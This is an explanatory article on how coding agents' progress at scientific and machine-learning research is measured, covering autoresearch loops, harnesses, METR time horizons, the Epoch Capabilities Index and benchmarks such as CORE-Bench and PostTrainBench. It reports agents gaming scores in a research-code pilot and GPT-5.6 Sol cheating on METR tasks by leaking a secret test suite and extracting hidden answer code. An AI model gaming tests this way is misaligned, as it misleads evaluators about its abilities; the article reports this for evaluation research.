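# How fast coding agents are improving at scientific research

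## What research agents do and how their progress is measured

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which most people use to fix bugs and add features to software. But much of the work in science, and almost all of it in machine-learning research, also consists of writing programs and running experiments on a computer. Since about 2023, researchers have tested how much of that work an agent can do with little human help.

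Such tests can measure how good an agent is today, or how much better it is than earlier agents. Predicting when parts of research might run without people requires knowing the rate of improvement, which is harder to measure than the current level because a score depends on many things besides the model.

### The research loop

The simplest version of the loop is a recipe called *autoresearch*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agent gets a fixed dataset, a fixed metric and one file it may edit, and it keeps only the changes that raise the score. In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation*, Lekavičius, Kömürcü and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to a program that learns to mark solar panels in aerial photographs.

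At each step the agent reads the current training program, the printed results of the last run and a short instruction file. It then edits the program, changing parts such as the loss function (the error that training tries to reduce) or the learning-rate schedule (how large a correction the network makes at each stage). The edited program trains for one hour, and an evaluation function that the agent cannot change scores the result on 256 validation images. The score is intersection over union, the area where predicted and true panels overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the score beats the best so far, the software keeps the edit. Otherwise, or if the run crashes, it restores the previous version.

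In one of the three campaigns, the agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the starting program scored 0.723. A loss function that directly rewards overlap added 0.103, by far the largest gain. A learning-rate schedule better suited to a one-hour run added 0.012. Smaller gains followed, the smallest of them 0.0001. After 24 experiments, including the unmodified starting program, the agent had kept nine edits and discarded 14, and the score was 0.858.

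The final program scored 0.836 on 256 test images that weren't used to select edits, down from 0.858 on the validation images. Repeatedly selecting edits on the same validation images probably explains some of the drop. An earlier paper had reached 0.833 with extra synthetic images and a longer training schedule. The team ran each edit only once, so gains in the third decimal may be noise. Another campaign with the same model and hardware also reached 0.858, with a largely different set of edits.

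Frontier agents get broader tasks. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four of them a scientific paper with its code, its data and a metric to improve, plus eight H200 GPUs (Nvidia data-centre chips) and 12 hours to work without human intervention. The agents had to find their way around someone else's research code. Claude Opus 4.6 worked for essentially the full 12 hours, reading logs and planning the next round, while Codex, running GPT-5.4, committed early to one long script and waited for it to finish.

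Agents with similar final scores can differ in how well they do each part of the research. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) graded three parts separately on 36 tasks: whether the agent picks directions that lead quickly to a strong solution, whether its code runs and gives correct results, and whether it keeps good results and recovers from bad ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar overall scores, 0.663 and 0.652 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tied on choice of direction. GPT-5.5 was clearly better at producing working code (0.958 against 0.889) but worse at keeping good results and recovering from bad ones (0.858 against 0.920).

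### Model, harness, tools and budget

An agent's harness is the software that feeds inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffold" for the instructions, tools and formats that the model works from, whereas Anthropic treats scaffold and harness as synonyms. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is the infrastructure that runs the test and grades the output.

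Harnesses matter most on long runs. A day of experiments produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to compress the history or restart the model with handover notes. Anthropic found that compression alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, and that it needed restarts. Another model might not need them, which is one reason a harness tends to suit some models better than others. When Li and colleagues moved GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to OpenAI's own Codex, its average score rose by 0.019. Kimi-K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained 0.055 in its native harness. The ranking of the three models compared did not change.

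Tools are functions that the harness lets the model call, such as a database query or a specialised calculation. Access to tools raised the scores of two Qwen reasoning models by 3.6% and 3.5% on the multi-step science problems in *SciAgentGym* (2026).

The time budget can outweigh all of this. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, normally stops an agent after 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the hard tasks within that limit and 76.5% when allowed 200 steps. Browsing is not research, but the same model gained 32 points with the extra steps, more than most new models bring.

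Money is a separate limit from time, because two agents can spend very different sums in the same number of hours. Li and colleagues set a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average score of 0.739 and GPT-5.5 had 0.663, but Opus cost more than five times as much, at about $90 per task compared with about $16.50 (at public prices without cache discounts). *AGL-SKILL* (2026) instead caps spending at $5, $10 or $25 per run, which makes it possible to measure what agents achieve for a given sum. It also varies the models and harnesses.

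### Four kinds of research task

Research tasks also differ in how people can check whether the agent succeeded, and progress on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

In a reproduction task, an agent tries to match results that have already been published. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, asks agents to replicate AI papers. The preparatory work of Zhong and colleagues shows what this can involve. They included a benchmark in their test only after rerunning its best published model and matching the paper's headline number within a tolerance. For three of the 20 benchmarks, the released code lacked a training pipeline they needed, which had to be supplied. Claude Opus 4.6 assisted, and human reviewers decided whether the numbers matched.

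In a metric task, the agent tries to improve a score, and there is no known answer to match. One task in the same test is to detect cones in images of Mars. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the detection network RetinaNet with another established design, Faster R-CNN, and mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detection) rose from 16.5 to 30.4. A script can grade this in minutes, and nobody has to judge whether the idea was good. But an agent may improve the score without doing the task better. In a pilot on unmodified research code, Zhong and colleagues found severe cases of this in 5 of 12 tasks, and they then moved the test data and the scoring out of the agent's reach.

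A specified analysis comes with a fixed question and a checklist of what a complete answer must contain. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) contains such tasks for software engineering. One task is to explain why an email-forwarding service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. A complete answer must demonstrate the underlying database fault, trace several misrouted replies, and include at least one case in which no contact matches. GPT-5.4 in Codex set up a live database, planted two contacts with the same address and showed the misrouting precisely, but it failed because it never tried the case without a match. Scientific data analysis can be graded the same way, with a language model or an expert checking each item.

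Open questions have no target number or checklist, and only experts can judge whether an answer is worth having. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) used a development version of their system to help investigate error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the usual backpropagation of errors. After limited human edits and checks, they submitted one paper, which the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted as a talk. This is an external judgement, but it covers a single paper that people helped produce, and acceptance is hard to convert into a score that can be tracked over time. Trend data therefore tend to come from metric tasks, where a script can grade each new model in exactly the same way.

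### Model ladders and the choice of axis

A model ladder is a series of increasingly capable models run on the same tasks, so that researchers can treat the change in score as a trend. To plot one, they have to choose what goes on the horizontal axis.

Release date is the obvious variable to plot progress against, and the only one that leads directly to a forecast. But it combines the effects of everything that changed between releases, including larger training runs, better algorithms, and more practice on agent-like tasks. It also puts small, cheap models next to flagship models from the same month, so a trend line usually follows only the best model at each date. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, would isolate one cause. But companies seldom disclose it for their leading models, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute each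 year.

The third option is a measure of general capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too near the maximum for the benchmark to tell them apart. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

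$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Take two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and 25% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21); at 150 the expected scores are 59% and 72%. The same ten points of capability thus appear as a gain of 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other, and raw percentages are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

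The fit estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or compute. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. This relationship may have changed since the launch.

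The index has weaknesses as an axis. New data shift the values of old models, so a ladder should take all its values from one edition. Developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks, which inflates its ECI. A single number may also leave out capabilities that matter on long runs. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten model versions on 71 research and engineering tasks. They found that the mixture of capabilities associated with a high early score differed from the mixture associated with continued improvement afterwards. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at similar scores and then diverged. The exact mixtures are unreliable because there were only four or five models per task category, but the divergence shows that models with similar early scores can later perform differently.

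*FrontierCS 2* (2026) avoids part of the problem by applying the same statistics directly to research and development tasks, which puts the agents' ability and the tasks' difficulty on one scale. The median task's difficulty is about equal to the strongest agent's ability, so later models can still score higher.

### What can pass for progress

A comparison of successive models supports a claim about the models only if everything else is held constant: tasks, instructions, harness, tools, hardware, budget, number of runs and grading. *VeRO* (2026), a framework for testing agents that improve other agents, enforces some of these controls in software. It records every change as a snapshot, blocks evaluation calls beyond the budget and locks the versions of all supporting programs.

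The harness is the hardest item to hold constant. Raghavendra and colleagues ran the same models in their makers' harnesses and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved per attempt, plus or minus about three points.

| Model | Maker's harness | Minimal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.9 | 38.9 |
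| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 38.0 |

The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is about seven points in either column, but comparing a score from one column with a score from the other can make it look like four points or ten. A minimal harness gives a cleaner comparison of models, while the maker's harness is closer to what users get. Either can be used to track progress across a series of models, provided every model is tested with the same kind of harness.

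"The same budget" is also ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims up to 30% faster output, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The newer model may therefore get more tokens to work with for the same money or in the same time. Someone choosing an agent may want to count that as progress, but it reflects improvements in price and speed rather than research skill.

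Exposure in training is harder to detect from outside. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the agents' code with the reference solutions and found no clear evidence of leakage. Research tasks pose a subtler problem because their papers and code are public from the start. Half the benchmarks in the suite of Zhong and colleagues come from a single 2025 conference, and Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include the benchmarks, their code and later papers that improved on them. Drawing on those papers would hardly be cheating, since a human researcher would read them too, but the gain would then reflect recall as much as research skill.

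An agent's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent tries will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and all three times about 42% of the time. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) warns that an apparently better system may be the same one run several times, with only the best result kept. Reporting the best run can also shrink a real difference between models. Across the seven models of Li and colleagues, the gap between the strongest and weakest was 0.237 using the average of three runs and 0.122 using the best of three, because the weaker models could often reach a good solution but did so less reliably.

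### From MLAgentBench to general-purpose agents

MLAgentBench (2023) was an early test of whether a language model could run machine-learning experiments and improve on them step by step. MLE-bench extended this to longer engineering jobs, from preparing data to debugging and training. RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on open-ended research engineering. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) recounts that gains on MLGym-Bench often came from adjusting hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) rather than from new hypotheses or algorithms. That observation still fits the solar-panel runs.

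Another line of work aimed to automate the whole research process, including writing the paper. The first AI Scientist, introduced by the company Sakana AI in 2024, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and drafted manuscripts, but it followed a fixed order of steps and needed a human to provide a code template for each topic. Version 2, in 2025, dropped the templates and searched a branching tree of experiments. In the 2026 successor, Lange and colleagues give each step to general-purpose coding agents, several of them working in parallel. Researchers once had to build functions such as editing files, running commands and recovering from errors by hand, but much of this now comes with products that engineers use every day.

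Careful testing takes months, and the agent being tested changes whenever a company releases a new model. Li and colleagues spent about $100,000 on model use alone and finished their runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on July 10, 2026. By mid-November, TecAdmin was listing Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the new flagship models.

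## Task length: how long a job agents can finish

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures every task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. This puts a three-second question and an eight-hour programming project on the same scale, so METR can compare models from 2019 and 2026, which no single benchmark could do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another 66 were single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.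 An eight-hour task is to modify a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

### From working hours to a success curve

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

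Next, each agent tries each task several times (eight in the original study), and a script marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, that is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

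where *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that METR takes difficulty from human working time and not from the models' own scores.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks (invented numbers). The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, are +1.39 at one hour and −1.39 at 16 hours. In the formula, log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The line through these two points crosses zero at four hours, so *h* is four hours. The log-odds drop by 2.77 while the logarithm of length rises by ln 16, which is also 2.77, so *β* is 1. The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from

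$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% this is four hours times one quarter, or one hour, which returns the first data point.

Real results scatter around the line, so METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. To get an interval, it repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

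A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks the measurements. An agent's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if its steps depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

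### From four minutes to 16 hours

In the original study, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its 32 failures, and its failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

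In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The table shows some of these estimates and a later result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The later result comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
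| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Apr 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

The intervals of similar models overlap heavily, so the table can't be used to tell which of them is better. The trend across models is more reliable, because if the suite contains unusually easy tasks of a certain length, they raise every model's horizon together and barely change the slope.

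All the rows except the last predate a correction. METR's software had penalised steep curves, a common way to stabilise a fit. METR (2026) explained in March that this had made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which falls between the last two rows, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

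METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker on May 8, 2026, with a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks METR then used. In early September, Mythos Preview was still the last entry, and the tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR published its next results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

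### Extrapolating to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees often start to be useful after about that long, and many substantial software projects take a month or less. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. The calendar time needed depends on which models the trend line includes. The table uses the doubling times from version 1.1, with METR's central figure for Mythos Preview and both ends of its interval as starting points.

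| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Months from 8.5 h | Months from 16 h | Months from 55 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 28 | 22 | 10 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 18 | 15 | 7 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 13 | 10 | 5 |

Extrapolating from 16 hours in April 2026, agents would reach a month-long horizon in early 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, depending on the period used to fit the trend. Uncertainty about Mythos Preview's actual horizon affects the date about as much.

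METR fitted trends to all three windows before it measured Mythos Preview, so that model can be used to test their predictions. Starting from o3's two hours in April 2025, the doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predict about 7, 13 and 32 hours a year later. METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and 7 hours is below the whole interval for that measurement. This is evidence against using the full period since 2019 to predict the next year or two. It doesn't show which of the two shorter windows predicts better, and it relies on one model at the limit of what the task suite can measure.

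The doubling time since 2024 is the shortest of the three and the least well supported. METR gives intervals for the other two but not for this one. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. It was 109 days with the original 170 tasks and 89 days with 228 tasks and a slightly different set of models. Nobody knows whether the causes of the recent pace will last. Kwa and colleagues expected training on agent-like tasks, and eventually automated AI research, to speed up the trend, and limits on computing power to slow it down.

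The paper's central estimate for the month-long horizon was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. Given Mythos Preview's result, even the date in the slowest row of the table is well before 2029.

All of these dates are for a 50% success rate. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate. For Opus 4.6 the gap is about tenfold, with an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes based on METR's figures. Growing from that to 167 hours, or a month of work, would take 7.2 doublings, which is 21 to 46 months from the model's release in February 2026. Agents would therefore reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks around November 2027 on the fastest trend, in autumn 2028 on the middle one and near the end of 2029 on the slowest.

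Some work needs much higher reliability than that. If the curve for Opus 4.6 held at higher success rates, its 98% horizon would be about one minute. But Kwa and colleagues warn that the suite is too small to measure horizons at such high success rates, so this estimate deserves little weight.

### Few long tasks and rough human times

A horizon near 16 hours depends on very few data points. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for five and relies on estimates for the rest. In February, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

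The human times are rough even where they exist. In its March analysis, METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors matter most for the tasks with the longest recorded times, some of which probably rank there because their times are too high. Correcting for this could lower the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

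The horizons may also be too low, because METR leaves out failed human attempts, which would suggest that some tasks take longer than their recorded times. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

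Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. If every task is half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the percentage error grew or shrank with task length. That could have happened. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and in notes from METR (2026), a main contributor to the original paper reports a colleague's worry that biased estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

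A doubling may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, while outside this range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to five hours.

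This weakens any trend that starts with GPT-4, whose 3.5-minute horizon lies on the flat stretch. Some of the rapid growth after 2023 may just be models crossing that stretch. But growth did not slow afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour to Mythos Preview at 16 hours, the horizon doubled four times in a little over 13 months, or about once every 100 days. This rate is calculated from two uncertain endpoints, but both are beyond the flat stretch, where doublings are easier.

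Because of the choice of curve, failures on easy tasks can *raise* the estimated horizon. If an agent completes 60% of four-hour tasks and 98% of six-minute tasks, the curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of 6.1 hours. If it completes only 90% of the six-minute tasks, the curve is flatter and reaches 50% at 9.2 hours, so the worse agent gets the longer horizon. METR found this effect in its own data. When it counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

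METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, mostly downwards. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope and estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

A handful of tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the curve can. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, where the agent has to improve a score by repeated experiments. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model may just be very good at this kind of optimisation. That skill would help automate metric tasks in research, but a suite with fewer of them would have produced a much shorter horizon for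 the same model.

### How cheating changes the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

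METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave out of the data | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol's task length is 11.3 hours under one scoring rule, slightly behind Opus 4.6, and 270 hours under another, which is past the month-long milestone. The two results are 4.6 doublings apart, more than the 3.4 doublings between 16 hours and a working month.

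None of the three rules for scoring cheating reliably measures what the model can do. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

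METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result isn't independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

### Well-specified software tasks as a stand-in for research

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and come with a script that checks the answer. Much research has none of these properties. METR acknowledges on its tracker page that the tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

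Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. However, a script can grade even the messier tasks, and METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when the grading covers all of the work rather than only what an algorithm can check.

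Time horizons outside software vary widely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas including self-driving and using computers through a graphical interface. Horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, in part because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. The trends were exponential in these areas too. In a separate test using freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no relation to how often a model succeeded, although price should be a fair guide to working time. METR's January notes describe this result as still unexplained.

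METR's task times also depend on how well the people it timed knew the project, and they came to each task without that knowledge, like a new employee. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, someone who knew the project well would finish a 16-hour task in about one to three hours.

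That helps explain a discrepancy with data from inside AI companies. In October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This implies a horizon far below METR's 16 hours. Naam takes such figures as evidence, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real research. The difference in context could account for much of the gap, though OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos Preview and should have been better.

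Naam's second point is harder to answer. He argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A constant handicap for messy work or missing context would lower the internal horizon without changing its growth rate. If the growth rates differ, the extrapolation to a working month does not apply to research, even with a corrected starting point. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish that they do.

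In its January notes, METR describes its estimates for individual models as imprecise and now defends the growth rate on software and research tasks as its main result. It also rejects the idea that doubling the horizon doubles the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. METR also calls it fraught to say what a horizon of months or years would mean in practice. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, and no task in the suite includes a conversation with another person.

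The November update tests some of this missing judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, a routine part of METR's own research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports.

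## Fixed benchmarks run on successive models

Running each new model on a fixed set of research tasks is a more direct way to track progress. It requires no estimates of human working time, and the tasks can be closer to research than most of METR's. But percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, and the harness and grading often change along with the model. Such changes account for a large part of the rise in scores on CORE-Bench, which agents have now saturated.

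### CORE-Bench: rerunning a paper's code

CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. It draws on 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, with 45 set aside for testing. At the hardest of three levels, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run and answer questions about the output, such as what a neural network's test accuracy was after epoch 10. The agent solves a task only if it gets every question right. Where results vary between runs, its answer must fall within a range calculated from three manual runs.

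In September 2024, the best agent was GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a harness the team had adapted to the benchmark, and it solved 21.5% of the hard tasks. Fifteen months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

The model, the harness and the grading all changed in between. The new model probably accounts for much of the initial rise to 42%, which Opus 4.5 scored in CORE-Agent, although the team had by then rebuilt CORE-Agent on different software. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then switched the harness to Claude Code, and the same model scored 78%. Finally, the team corrected the grading. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the grading script had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, some over tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task needed a dataset that was no longer online. These faults had hardly mattered when the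 best agent solved only a fifth of the tasks.

Other faults made the benchmark too easy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an old output file from which an agent could read the answer without running anything. It also found 15 tasks with errors. Scores are still near the ceiling on the corrected version, which has 39 tasks. In Codex, GPT-5 solved 33 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 38, while Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, GPT-5 solved 17 and GPT-5.2 solved all of them. So agents really can do this kind of task, including in fields the original benchmark didn't cover.

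### PaperBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench

In PaperBench, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes a program to reproduce its experiments without access to the original code. A language model then grades the result against a detailed rubric. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 separate requirements in total. In April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best initial score, 21.0%. PaperBench gives partial credit, so an agent can reach 21% without fully reproducing any paper, and the score is not directly comparable to the similar first result on CORE-Bench.

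MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In each one, the agent trains a model and submits its predictions. The agent's score is the share of competitions in which it would have won at least a bronze medal against the human entrants. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 16.9% in October 2024. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work raised this to as much as 47% during 2025 with a more advanced harness.

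RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks. In November 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead when both had eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32. METR's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that, on at least some of these tasks, agents have since matched what a human can do in a working day.

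### PostTrainBench: training a small model in ten hours

Companies build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then post-training it to follow instructions and solve problems. In PostTrainBench, an agent does the post-training. It gets a small base model, one target test, one H100 GPU and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. Rank and colleagues used four base models and seven tests, which cover maths, coding, science, function calling (using software tools in the correct format), creative writing and health advice. The score is an average that gives more weight to tests where the developers' own post-training raised scores less. The base models score 7.5% before post-training, and the official post-trained versions score 51.1%.

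Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%. Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% in February 2026. Much of this early progress may come from correcting the format of answers, because an untrained model often gets the answer right but writes it in the wrong form. The untrained models score 18.1% when the prompt includes a few worked examples, which is more than Opus 4.5 achieved by training them. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing such problems, but to find it much harder to approach 50%.

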